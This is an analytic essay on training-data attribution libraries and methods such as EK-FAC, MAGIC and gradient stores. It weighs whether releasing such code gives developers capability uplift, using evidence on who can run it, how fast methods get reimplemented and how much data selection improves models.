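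Outside evidence is mostly about methods, not libraries. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, tested EK-FAC against a method of their own that needs no curvature matrix. They take many small, noisy training steps around the finished model and record the losses after each one. The influence of an example is minus the covariance between its loss and the query's:

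$$\text{BIF}(z_m, z_q) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big).$$

On CIFAR-10 images, EK-FAC and the new method had similar LDS, both well above TRAK's, and EK-FAC was about five times as fast. EK-FAC was also more accurate on the small language model Pythia-14M. On the largest Pythia models, the new method was about 100 times as fast, but Kreer and colleagues scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries in that test, too few to make EK-FAC's initial fitting worthwhile. They also found that EK-FAC worked well with default settings, which they had little reason to exaggerate because their own method competes with it.

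The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) tests attribution methods on several language-model tasks. No method won on all of them, simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and the results changed with each task's design. For one task, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* use a Pythia-1B model trained on web text and rank methods by average score on questions such as those in school science exams. If the best method depends on the task, a library with many methods may be more useful than a faster version of one method, because users can try several.

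There is also some evidence that outsiders can use these tools on real models. HCAI-Lab used Bergson's version of TrackStar to compute influence scores for individual documents for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The scores are part of *Capabilibara* and anyone can download them, so researchers don't need a library for questions the scores already answer.

### Sorting the additions

Much of the code in the newer libraries reimplements what older ones already offered. Bergson added EK-FAC well over a year after Kronfluence did, and dattri-LLM now implements it too. The newer libraries give a user who already runs EK-FAC on a 3B model some speed and convenience, but premise 1 otherwise holds.

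The compute savings matter mostly to people near the limit of their budget. Halving GPU time makes little difference to a laboratory with thousands of GPUs, whereas compression can bring a job that needed a cluster onto a single machine. LogIX had already made compression public, so later libraries added only their improvements on it. The gain in scale is also incremental. Before dattri-LLM, compressed EK-FAC in an open library had reached 32B in these tests, and the newest code extends that to 110B at unknown accuracy.

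Premise 1 was weakest on accuracy. Before Bergson added MAGIC, a user of Kronfluence, LogIX or dattri could not get close to an LDS of 0.9 on a fine-tuned model by changing a setting. Bergson made that accuracy available, at least to users who had their own training runs and could wait for queries to be processed one at a time. A second public implementation of MAGIC would now need to use much less compute to add as much. AdamW-influence may do this for 7B models if the 16-step result holds for longer runs.

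Some additions let people ask new kinds of question. Bergson can attribute behaviour that has no single correct text. The user samples several replies, another model scores them, and the library weights each reply's gradient by how far its score exceeds the group's average. With dattri-LLM, a developer can score examples during training and drop the least useful ones before each update, by wrapping existing training code instead of rewriting it. Both features serve users whose problems the older libraries did not fit, though neither needs a new theory of influence.

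Public code also has limited support for mixture-of-experts models, a gap that none of the headline benchmarks show. These models, which include many recent language models, send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Quirke and colleagues found that Bergson and Kronfluence do not track the experts when the model stores them together in one block, as recent designs do. The older dattri can, but it runs on a single GPU and completed nothing larger than 1.5B in their tests. A library that did for large mixture-of-experts models what Kronfluence does for ordinary models would still be new.

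## Who can turn influence code into better models

A public library for large mixture-of-experts models would be new, but it would add little if everyone able to use it had already written their own. Premise 2 of the no-uplift argument is that those able to gain capability from any release already have what it offers. Gaining capability takes more than code, and few groups have everything else they would need.

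### What an attribution run needs

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's developer from an external attributor, such as a writer who wants to know how much her books contributed to a chatbot. The writer usually has none of the trained weights, training settings or data that the developer has. Methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE also require states saved during training.

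Outsiders who lack a model's weights can sometimes use a proxy model instead. Zhang and colleagues train a proxy on the same data and compute influence scores on it. If they can query the original model, they also train the proxy to match its outputs. Proxies from the same architecture family gave similar scores even when their size differed, but proxies from another family did not, even when trained to match the original's outputs. Untrained networks also gave somewhat informative scores, so a developer could screen data before training a model.

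Missing data is a harder problem, because nobody can score a document they don't have. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the data, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to publish summaries of it. But computing a gradient requires the document itself, so a summary isn't enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries, although small open-source teams had. Anthropic published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. The data itself remains private. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic describes Claude 4's training data as a "proprietary mix" that includes material from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users.

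The compute required depends mostly on the amount of data. At the speed Choe and colleagues reported for LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter model, computing the gradients for 100,000 fine-tuning examples of 512 tokens would take about three hours on one A100, or $12 at their rental price. A pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 885,000 A100-hours and cost $3.5 million. A company that could afford to train on that corpus could probably afford this too, but few universities could.

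| | Frontier laboratories | Developers who fine-tune open models | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their own | Open | Open |
| Pretraining data | Their own | Usually secret | Available for fully open models such as OLMo 3 |
| Fine-tuning data and checkpoints | Their own | Their own | Their own, or open |
| Compute | Enough for a whole corpus | Enough for fine-tuning data | Usually enough for a sample of a corpus |

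### Private code that began as public code

The clearest case of private attribution code comes from Cohere, which trains its own language models. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran EK-FAC on Cohere's 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They took six examples from each batch of pretraining data, in the original order, for a total of 5 million documents and 2.5 billion tokens. Query batching let them score about 100 queries in one pass. The curvature estimate for the larger model had about 320 billion entries, roughly nine times the model's parameter count.

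Ruis and colleagues say they cannot release their code because it is part of Cohere's internal infrastructure. This supports premise 2, since at least one company had working code for large models in 2024. But they based that code on Kronfluence, the public EK-FAC library. When they ran both their code and Kronfluence on GPT-2, the scores correlated at 0.993, and on average 47 of the top 50 documents were the same.

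Ruis and colleagues wrote their own influence code because, they said, Kronfluence could not handle models above about 1 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues later ran Kronfluence on a 14B model, so the limit may have come from the library as it was in 2024 or from Cohere's setup. To handle a 35B model, Ruis and colleagues split each curvature factor into four blocks and compressed the query gradients with a faster, approximate method. On GPT-2, scores computed with these shortcuts had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from the full calculation.

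Cohere would probably gain little from another EK-FAC library today, partly because it has already benefited from one, Kronfluence. How much Kronfluence helped is uncertain, because Juhan Bae, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on the 2023 EK-FAC study and could probably have managed without the library.

Ruis and colleagues also tested whether the scores affect accuracy, which matters more to a developer than log-probabilities. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, then removed 2,000 examples and trained again. Accuracy was 57 per cent after random removal, 43 per cent after removing the examples that plain gradient dot products ranked highest, and 38 per cent after removing those EK-FAC ranked highest. Dot products, which need no curvature code, thus produced about three-quarters of EK-FAC's effect beyond random removal. Ruis and colleagues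 suggest that curvature matters more in longer training runs than in the single pass they used. The test shows only that the scores find examples a model needs, which is easier than finding data that would improve it.

### What other laboratories have disclosed

Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC at Anthropic in 2023, and Chang and colleagues built a gradient store for an 8B model at Google DeepMind in 2024. Including Cohere, three companies are known to have had working tools by the end of 2024. Their later use of these tools is much harder to see. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was "even more excited" about extending influence functions to fine-tuning, the stage where it applies its alignment methods.

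In a more recent case, Anthropic used a different tool to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the tool, a method that trains Claude to put its internal activations into words, and says it helped researchers find the cause. According to a fuller account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, the explanations for one Russian reply suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Influence functions might have found the same examples, but Anthropic had another way to look for them.

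Laboratories can also change the data and retrain. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. This improved alignment, even after later reinforcement learning. Such experiments measure the effect that influence scores only estimate, at least for whole categories of data. Laboratories can also ask a language model to read and judge the documents. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say in *GhostBusters* that this can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Because of these alternatives, a laboratory without EK-FAC would gain less from getting it.

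The Opus 4.6 case doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned influence functions, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Meta use them on current products. The strongest public evidence of in-house code is therefore two or three years old. Three known cases make premise 2 plausible for this group. But in the invented example of uplift, one laboratory without the method would outweigh all the other developers, and the public evidence doesn't rule out that such a laboratory exists.

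### The 2024 forecast

*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) examined who would adopt attribution and when. Based on research done in June 2024, originally for the Future of Life Foundation, it forecast that efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models was two to five years away, between mid-2026 and mid-2029. The forecast allowed one to two years for researchers to show that compressed gradients stay accurate on large models and, in parallel, to develop tests of that accuracy. A leading laboratory would then need at least another year, and perhaps two or three, to scale the method up.

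Computation has scaled roughly as they expected. Li and colleagues have run LoRIF on a 70B model, and Liu and colleagues have run compressed EK-FAC at 110B. Evidence of accuracy has come more slowly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the results of filtering or reweighting the data. The earliest dates in the forecast have passed without a public demonstration of reliable attribution on a frontier model. A laboratory may have done it privately, and the later dates are still possible.

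Cheng and colleagues thought laboratories already had good reasons to invest in attribution, which could help them trace false claims to their sources, choose better data and build smaller models with the same abilities. A laboratory doesn't need permission to search its own data, and its researchers would run far fewer queries than the public. Offering the tool to outsiders is less attractive because the results could reveal trade secrets, private information or copyrighted text. Cheng and colleagues suggested that laboratories could return only public documents, or name a source without showing its text, but expected most to keep the tool to themselves.

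They also wrote that attribution didn't seem to be a priority for laboratories, largely because nobody had shown that it was feasible at scale. This weakens premise 2, at least as a description of 2024. A laboratory with a good reason to build a tool may still not build it if it doubts the tool will work. A convincing demonstration that attribution improves large models could change such a laboratory's plans more than another library would.

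### Having engineers and having the method

A team that could write EK-FAC in a few weeks may never have considered it, so the skill of laboratory engineers, often cited in defense of Premise 2, may not be enough to support it. Cheng and colleagues report that several independent AI researchers they spoke to did not know about recent advances in attribution. They thought laboratory leaders might also be underestimating the method, and that wider awareness could quickly bring investment. If so, the publicity from a release could by itself give a capable laboratory some uplift.

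The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a few conversations, and Cheng and colleagues don't say that these researchers worked at frontier laboratories. LoGra had appeared only a month earlier, so it isn't surprising that people had missed it. Bae, who co-wrote the report, also develops attribution methods and may rate their prospects more highly than others would. Since then, researchers have published several libraries and run them on much larger models. A frontier laboratory is very unlikely to first hear of the idea from a sixth EK-FAC implementation, though a new result could still surprise one.

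A laboratory may also know the method but have nobody working on it. Ruis and colleagues built their version inside Cohere's pretraining software so they could reuse its infrastructure for large models. Another laboratory would probably have to adapt a public library to its own software, so a release would save it some design work and debugging but not the work of adapting the code.

### Developers who fine-tune open models

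A company that fine-tunes an open model has the weights, its own data and any checkpoints it chose to save. It can afford the computation, as the $12 example shows. It usually lacks software and someone who knows how to use it. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for this group, and the no-uplift argument depends on the public libraries being good enough.

Cheng and colleagues expected attribution to become practical for fine-tuned models first, because fine-tuning uses orders of magnitude fewer training examples. A developer can then keep more of each gradient, perhaps 64,000 numbers instead of 16,000, and compare a query with every stored example instead of using an approximate search. If the dataset is small enough, she can also retrain the model without the examples she suspects.

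Better influence code doesn't provide access to missing training data or gradients. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can't trace what it learned in pretraining unless its developer also published the pretraining data. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's API has the fine-tuning data but not the gradients, and would need a proxy model.

### Academics and what they publish

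Academics can study pretraining when a model's weights and data are both open. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), for which HCAI-Lab ran Bergson on OLMo 3, scored pretraining documents against four benchmarks of social and scientific ability. The scores of individual documents were too noisy to show where an ability came from, so the researchers grouped the documents into 576 combinations of topic and format. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the corpus. As a partial check, the researchers made the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for a test of social reasoning, and performance on the matching benchmark fell more than with random baselines.

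Three of Matlin's co-authors, Lucia Quirke, Louis Jaburi and Stella Biderman, also wrote Bergson, so the study is weaker evidence than it first appears that other people can use the library. But open data does let people outside the laboratories try such work. Rosser and Lee, working in the MATS research-training programme, fine-tuned a cheaper version of OLMo 3 and tried to remove unwanted behaviours by filtering out the documents responsible. This had little effect, except on the model's tendency to refuse requests.

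Few academics train models that compete with those of frontier laboratories, but the laboratories can read what academics publish. The Cohere study, whose lead author was at University College London, shows how findings can spread without the code that produced them. When Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, they found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the 7B model, but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do a similar calculation, sometimes in code. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

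Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on data that demonstrates procedures instead of trying to cover every case. A laboratory can follow that advice without running any attribution code, so a library that only academics use may still improve models elsewhere. The sum over user groups leaves out this benefit because it counts only what each group gains from using the release itself. The benefit may be small, since a laboratory could also compare small models trained with and without such data.

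## How long an unreleased method stays out of reach

Premise 3 of the no-uplift argument is that others would soon supply whatever one group withholds. Four of the attribution methods described above first reached most people as papers without usable code, so their recent history gives some idea of how long "soon" is.

### From paper to open code

The table lists the earliest open code that has a known date, or a date by which it must have existed.

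| Method | Paper | Earliest dated open code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC for language models | August 2023 | Kronfluence, March 2024 | at most 7 months |
| SOURCE | May 2024 | Bergson, by June 2026 | at most 25 months |
| TrackStar | October 2024 | Bergson, by June 2026 | at most 20 months |
| MAGIC | April 2025 | Bergson, January to March 2026 | 9 to 11 months |

Ecosyste.ms lists Kronfluence's GitHub repository as created on 12 March 2024, with an early downloadable version at about the same time. Some outsiders released code sooner. A blog post that appeared soon after the EK-FAC paper, *Influence functions—why, what and how*, linked to working PyTorch code. Its author used hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs during a forward or backward pass, to record each layer's inputs and output gradients, which are all K-FAC needs to compute its two factors. The author tried the code on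 a digit classifier and a two-layer transformer that predicted the next character, and warned that bugs were "quite possible". appliedAI also added EK-FAC to pyDVL in version 0.8.1, as promised.

Neither could replace Kronfluence for someone with a billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues count pyDVL among the libraries that mostly suit smaller, older models. Outsiders could apparently implement the equations quite quickly, but making the code run on large models took longer.

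The early version of Kronfluence carried a warning on PyPI that it had not reached a stable release. Version 1.0.1 came out on 17 July 2024, eleven months after the paper. According to its release notes, it fixed a bug in the curvature calculation for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and updated the results. The first code therefore took seven months to appear, and code that a careful user would trust took closer to eleven.

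The SOURCE entry is the least certain. Quirke and colleagues claim that Bergson has the first open implementation, but Juhan Bae, who co-invented SOURCE and wrote Kronfluence, has also published one under his GitHub name, pomonam. It is in *Simple Influence*, a small library for trying out methods, and Bae recommends Kronfluence for production use. It is unclear which implementation came first, so the actual delay may be far shorter than 25 months.

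Bae also planned to add SOURCE to Kronfluence, according to the July 2024 release notes, but version 1.0.1 was still the latest release in 2025. Even an inventor who wants to release code may take a long time to do it.

The TrackStar figure is probably too long as well, because the Bergson library existed before its paper appeared in June 2026. Jaburi and co-authors used the library for a workshop paper in 2025.

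Lead time ends when users get an equivalent method, even if the exact code is still unreleased. LogIX was public by July 2024, three months before the TrackStar paper, and its method did nearly as well on the tail-patch test, so someone who wanted that kind of attribution barely had to wait. But nothing public came near MAGIC's accuracy on a fine-tuned model, so nine to eleven months is a fair estimate of how much sooner users would have had MAGIC if its inventors had released code with the paper.

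### What four cases can show

The table includes only methods that somebody eventually implemented, so it leaves out any that everyone ignored or that people tried and failed to reproduce. Even without that bias, four successes out of four are weak evidence that open code always follows. If only 47 per cent of such methods ever got an open implementation, all four would still have got one about 5 per cent of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). If the next gap comes from the same distribution as these four, it has a one-in-five chance of being longer than any of them.

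The cases are not independent either. Three of the four dates come from Bergson, so they partly measure when one team at EleutherAI decided to build a library. The fourth measures how long an inventor took to publish his own method. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described the EK-FAC study as work he did as a visiting researcher at Anthropic with his students Bae and Cem Anil. The study relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research and on infrastructure that Nelson Elhage built. Bae already knew every detail of the method when he started on Kronfluence, so other people would probably have needed longer to produce a library as good.

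The time before open code appears also doesn't seem to depend on how hard a method is to implement. SOURCE is mostly EK-FAC at a few checkpoints plus a formula, while MAGIC has to differentiate through gradients. To do this on models split across several GPUs, Quirke and colleagues had to use SimpleFSDP, a newer version of PyTorch's splitting tool. Yet open MAGIC code arrived within a year, and SOURCE may have taken longer. A plausible reason is that researchers choose what to reimplement by how useful it looks, and MAGIC was far more accurate. If so, premise 3 is most reliable for the methods that would improve models the most, and withholding those methods would delay others the least. Two cases, one with an uncertain date, can't establish this.

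### Withholding the idea as well as the code

All four gaps start when a paper is published, so they measure how long it takes to reimplement a method someone has already explained, not how long it takes to invent one.

Even an incomplete paper helps a great deal in reimplementing a method. Quirke and colleagues reimplemented MAGIC using all but two of the settings from its GPT-2 experiment. The MAGIC paper doesn't give the batch size, and the results are sensitive to a small constant in the Adam optimizer. They chose a batch size of 64 and set the constant to $10^{-6}$. Their LDS was similar to the published one, which was good evidence that their code was right. They could check SOURCE and EK-FAC the same way. The TrackStar paper reports no LDS, so they could say only that their low score for that method was consistent with its heavy compression.

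A group that has seen no paper has neither the algorithm nor a target to aim for, and it may not believe that the method can work. Suppose that $N$ groups work independently, that each would find the idea at an average rate of $r$ times a year, and that a fraction $q$ of finders publish. The chance that somebody has published it after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-Nrqt},$$

and the average wait is $1/(Nrq)$ years. With four groups, a rate of one discovery every two years and prompt publication by all, the average wait is six months, and the chance of publication within a year is 86 per cent. If the four groups share so many people and ideas that they amount to one, the average wait is two years and the chance falls to 39 per cent. If half of the finders keep the idea private, the wait doubles again.

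These rates are invented, and independent groups are hard to count. The best evidence that there are many is gradient compression. In February 2024, Xia and co-authors published LESS, which filters data using compressed gradients stored on disk. LoGra followed in May and TrackStar in October, so three teams released closely related ways to store and reuse gradients within eight months. Later versions include GraSS (2025), which makes the gradients sparse before projecting them.

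But these teams drew on the same earlier work. Quirke and colleagues trace the two-sided projection of each layer, which both LoGra and TrackStar use, to a 2020 paper by Pruthi and co-authors. Chang and colleagues also compared TrackStar with LoGra, so they knew about LoGra by the time they published. If the LoGra team had not published, somebody else would very likely have published a projected gradient store in 2024 anyway. This is a reason to accept premise 3 for improvements that follow naturally from public work and that several teams need.

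Methods that follow a training run are a weaker case. SOURCE appeared in 2024. In 2025, Jiachen Wang and co-authors published data value embeddings, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, also approximate how an example's effect carries through later updates. Another team developed MAGIC. AdamW-influence, which matched MAGIC in the short GPT-2 test, followed in May 2026, thirteen months after MAGIC. So several teams worked on the same problem, but it took about a year to reach similar accuracy with a different method, even with the MAGIC paper available to read.

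Independent discoveries of how to apply influence functions to very large models are hard to find. EK-FAC had been public since 2018 and influence functions had been used in deep learning since 2017, but nobody published the combination on a language model with tens of billions of parameters until 2023. Published methods can evidently go uncombined for a while, but those five years overstate the delay that secrecy could cause today, because for much of that time few people had such models or a reason to trace their training data.

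Grosse and Bae also co-wrote much of this work, including SOURCE, LoGra and the 2023 study. If they had published nothing, some of the "others" in premise 3 would not have published either.

### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, should shorten these gaps, though there is little direct evidence of this from attribution libraries. Liu and colleagues say they used generative AI tools to implement methods in dattri-LLM and reviewed the results for correctness. They don't say how much time this saved.

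The publication dates also don't show how fast an agent could rebuild a stranger's work. dattri-LLM includes AdamW-influence and a new method for selecting data during training, both of which appeared in papers from May 2026, four months before the library's own paper. But three of the library's five authors had worked on at least one of those methods, and the team could compare its version of the data-selection method with an existing implementation.

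How much time coding agents are likely to save depends on which steps they speed up. Before outsiders can use a withheld method, someone has to notice the paper, decide that it is worth the effort, and write, check and release the code. Suppose this takes nine months, including three to write the code. An agent that writes code ten times as fast would cut the total only to 6.3 months. Saving more than three months would require agents to speed up the other steps too.

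Agents can probably speed up the checking, but attribution code is hard to check because a faulty version still returns a ranked list of documents, and the top ones may look sensible. The mismatched transposes in the 2023 paper and the bug in early versions of Kronfluence are mistakes of this kind. An agent that implements EK-FAC today can compare its scores with those of an existing library, as Ruis and colleagues did. For a new method with no public code, it would need published results, such as an LDS on a public dataset, and enough compute to retrain a small model hundreds of times. It could then revise the code until it reproduced those results.

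This makes a detailed paper more useful to outsiders than it was in 2023, and makes withholding the code less effective. Researchers wrote most of the code in the table before 2026, so the next gap will probably be shorter than those.

Agents have less effect on the decision to release. Liu and colleagues, for example, are waiting for a venue to accept their paper before they officially release dattri-LLM, so faster programming wouldn't shorten the delay.

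### Choices short of full release

A group with a new method can publish everything, publish the paper without code, wait, or share the method with selected people. Each choice delays different users. We can compare the choices using the invented example from earlier, where each month of lead time was worth 0.1 units of compute for frontier laboratories and 0.006 for other developers, and a full release gave the laboratories three months and the other developers nine.

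Suppose also that a frontier laboratory would need one month to write the code from a paper and that other developers would wait seven months for an open version. In the last row, the group shares the method with only a few university teams, and the method becomes public after two months.

| Choice | Frontier lead time | Other developers' lead time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 3 months | 9 months | 0.354 units |
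| Paper now, no code | 2 months | 2 months | 0.212 units |
| Full release after six months | none | 3 months | 0.018 units |
| Selected teams, public after two months | 1 month | 7 months | 0.142 units |

Publishing a method without its code removes more than three-quarters of the uplift to other developers but only a third of the uplift to frontier laboratories. That may suit a group worried about how many developers can use the method, but it is a poor choice for one worried about the most capable models. The 2023 EK-FAC release left out the code.

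Waiting affects everyone, including the strongest laboratories, because it withholds the idea too. But it can't hold users back beyond the date when they would have got the method elsewhere. A delay of $D$ months removes $\min(D, t_g)$ months from a group's lead time $t_g$. If nobody knows when a rival will publish, and the wait is random with an average of $m$ months, a delay removes on average

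$$m\,\big(1 - e^{-D/m}\big)$$

months. With an average wait of a year, a delay of six months removes 4.7 months of lead time, a year removes 7.6 and two years 10.4. The second year of silence buys less than three months, while anyone who would have used the method well waits the whole time unless a rival publishes first.

The one advantage of a delay over the other choices is that the group can change its mind. It can shorten the delay if a rival announces a similar result, or extend it if the method turns out to matter more than expected. Once the paper is out, the group can no longer hold back the idea, though it can still hold back the code.

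Whether a method shared with selected people stays private depends on who they are and what they agree to. Knowledge can leave a laboratory through the people who worked there. Bae worked on Anthropic's 2023 study at the company and released a public library seven months after the paper, though this wasn't a leak because Anthropic had already published the method. Academics build careers on papers and software, so a method shared with them will probably become public unless they have agreed otherwise. Cohere kept more back, since its code stayed inside the company.

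A group can also release the tool but withhold something it made with it. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find which words in a set of training texts improved a model's score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. They published the library and the overall result, but not the final artifacts. Withholding these delays a skilled team only briefly if it has the same model, the same texts and enough compute, because it could repeat the calculation. But it keeps a ready-made guide to the most hazardous text away from everyone else, and other users of the library lose nothing.

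## How much influence-based data selection improves models

Premise 4 of the no-uplift argument is that the capability gain is small even for developers who use the tools. If that is true, it hardly matters who has the code or how soon others would publish it. The invented example of uplift assumed that better data selection saves 1 per cent of compute. Published results range from halving pretraining compute to doing no better than random selection. Much of this spread comes from which baselines researchers used and whether they counted the compute used for scoring.

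### From scores to a training set

To select training data, a developer starts with a target set, a small collection of examples of what the model should do well, such as benchmark questions with their answers. She scores every candidate training example against the target set, then trains the model on only the highest-scoring examples or gives them more weight in training.

The simplest score comes from looking at a single training step. Let $L_V$ be the average loss on the target set. One step of gradient descent on example $z$, at learning rate $\eta$, changes it by about

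$$L_V\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)\big)-L_V(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_V(\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

so the examples with the largest dot products lower the target loss most. An influence function adds the inverse curvature between the two gradients. In both cases the developer can average the target gradients into one vector, so selecting for a fixed target takes only a single query against the whole pool of candidates.

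Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, name two assumptions behind choosing examples this way. The target set must come from the same distribution as the eventual test, and each added example must help, but by less and less as the selection grows. A simple ranking ignores these diminishing returns. If two candidates teach the same fact and a third, with a slightly lower score, teaches a different one, the two that teach the same fact still rank first.

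### Three methods from 2024

The best-known influence-based method for selecting fine-tuning data is LESS, by Mengzhou Xia and co-authors. It trains the model briefly on part of the candidate pool, stores compressed gradients from several checkpoints, and ranks each candidate by how similar its gradients are to those of a few target examples. Xia and her co-authors compared LESS with random selection and with training on the whole pool. A model fine-tuned on the top 5 per cent often did better than one fine-tuned on the whole pool.

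DsDm, by Logan Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Aleksander Madry, selects pretraining data by using TRAK to estimate how including each document would change the loss on a set of target tasks, then keeping the documents that lower it most. Engstrom and his co-authors reported that baseline methods needed about twice the compute to reach the same performance. They also found that choosing documents that resemble "high-quality" sources was sometimes no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

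MATES, by Zichun Yu, Spandan Das and Chenyan Xiong, updates its data selection during pretraining because a model needs different data at different stages. At intervals, it measures how a single training step on each of a sample of documents changes the loss on a target task. A small language model learns to predict those effects and then scores the rest of the pool. In tests on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the C4 web corpus, MATES beat random selection and halved the compute needed to reach a given performance.

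If these results carried over to frontier laboratories, premise 4 would be plainly false. In the invented example, where saving 1 per cent of compute was worth one unit a month, halving compute would be worth 50. But the pretrained models were small, and the factor of two is relative to particular baselines. A laboratory that already filters its data well has less to gain than one that starts with a random sample of the web.

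### Counting the compute that selection uses

Most studies of selection fix the number of training examples and ask which ones give the best model. Yin and Rush fix the total compute instead, and they charge each method for scoring every candidate, including those it rejects. With $\mathcal{D}$ as the pool, $S$ as the selection and $K$ as the compute budget, the constraint is

$$C_{\text{train}}(S)+\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}C_{\text{score}}(x)\;\le\;K.$$

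BM25, a keyword-search formula, runs on an ordinary processor and takes almost no compute. Comparing embeddings from a small model takes a little more. Perplexity selection, which ranks text by how well a language model predicts it, needs one forward pass per candidate. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes.

Training on an example also takes about three forward passes' worth. So if a developer scores the pool by gradients, using the model she intends to train, she could have trained on the entire pool once for the same money. To save anything, she has to score with a smaller model. Suppose she keeps a fraction $f$ of the pool and the model she trains is $r$ times as large as the one she scores with. Relative to one pass of training over the whole pool, the total costs are roughly

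$$C_{\text{gradient}}=f+\frac{1}{r},\qquad C_{\text{perplexity}}=f+\frac{1}{3r},\qquad C_{\text{BM25}}\approx f.$$

With $r=10$ and $f=0.05$, gradient selection costs 15 per cent of a full pass, two-thirds of it for scoring.

Yin and Rush also model the benefit of data selection, assuming that models approach the same final performance under every method but approach it faster with better-chosen data. In a simplified form of their model, training on a fraction $f$ of the pool achieves a share $1-e^{-\lambda f}$ of the possible improvement. For a simulation, they set $\lambda$ to 5 for random data, 10 for BM25, 40 for perplexity and 80 for gradients. The table applies those values to the compute requirements above, with $r=10$.

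| Total compute, relative to one full pass | Random | BM25 | Perplexity | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 49% | cannot finish scoring |
| 11% | 42% | 67% | 95% | 55% |
| 15% | 53% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

BM25 beats gradient selection at the two smaller budgets and perplexity beats it at all three, even though the simulation assumes that a model learns 16 times as fast from gradient-selected data as from randomly selected data.

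Real training runs gave similar results. Yin and Rush trained over 600 models, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on factual questions, hard reasoning tasks and instruction-following. The selection methods that needed more compute were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget. Yin and Rush estimate from curves fitted to these runs that perplexity selection becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model. For gradient selection, which they tested using LESS, the ratio is about 10, as when a 7-billion-parameter model scores data for a 70-billion-parameter one.

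Yin and Rush assume that all methods reach the same maximum performance. This favours methods that need little compute, because selection can then only save compute and never produce a better final model. The LESS results contradict that assumption, since training on a selected 5 per cent of the data often beat training on all of it. Compute is also a weak constraint on fine-tuning at a large company. Yin and Rush's full fine-tuning set has close to 100 million tokens, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many takes about $4\times10^{19}$ operations, perhaps a few dozen GPU-hours. A laboratory would readily use that much compute again for a noticeably better model. Their compute accounting is much more relevant to pretraining, where compute is usually the main constraint.

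Yin and Rush acknowledge that gradient methods make more sense for someone who trains the same base model for many tasks. A gradient store is designed for this case. If ten target tasks share one store, scoring with a full-sized model takes a tenth of a pass per task, the same compute as scoring for a single task with a model one-tenth the size.

For a developer with one target, the newer stores save very little time. Li and colleagues' small OLMo store saves about 12 minutes per batch of queries, but computing the gradients took nearly three days. Their more accurate OLMo setting took four hours longer to prepare than LoGra, and its faster queries would make up for that only after 46 batches. The Bayesian method of Kreer and colleagues avoids curvature, but it needs a forward pass over every candidate each time it samples new parameters, so with more than about three samples it takes more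 compute than calculating each gradient once.

### Cheap rivals

Influence scores benefit a developer only to the extent that they improve on the selection method she would otherwise use, and methods that need little compute can be hard to beat. In the removal test that Quirke and colleagues ran on encyclopedia text, BM25 did nearly as much damage as EK-FAC. For pretraining, the DataComp-LM project compared several filters in 2024 and got its best results from a fastText classifier, a very small model that judges a document by its words and short phrases. It beat filters that ran a language model over each document. The comparison did not include influence functions, so it doesn't show whether they would beat this strong baseline.

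A classifier needs examples of good text, and it scores text the same way for every model. Influence scores can find useful text that doesn't look like the target, as when code helps with mathematics. This is the best reason to expect them to outperform a classifier, and DsDm's finding about "high-quality" sources supports it. But once researchers have used influence scores to learn that a kind of text helps, they can train a classifier to find more of it. MATES does something similar by training a small model to predict the effects of documents.

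### Dropping examples during training

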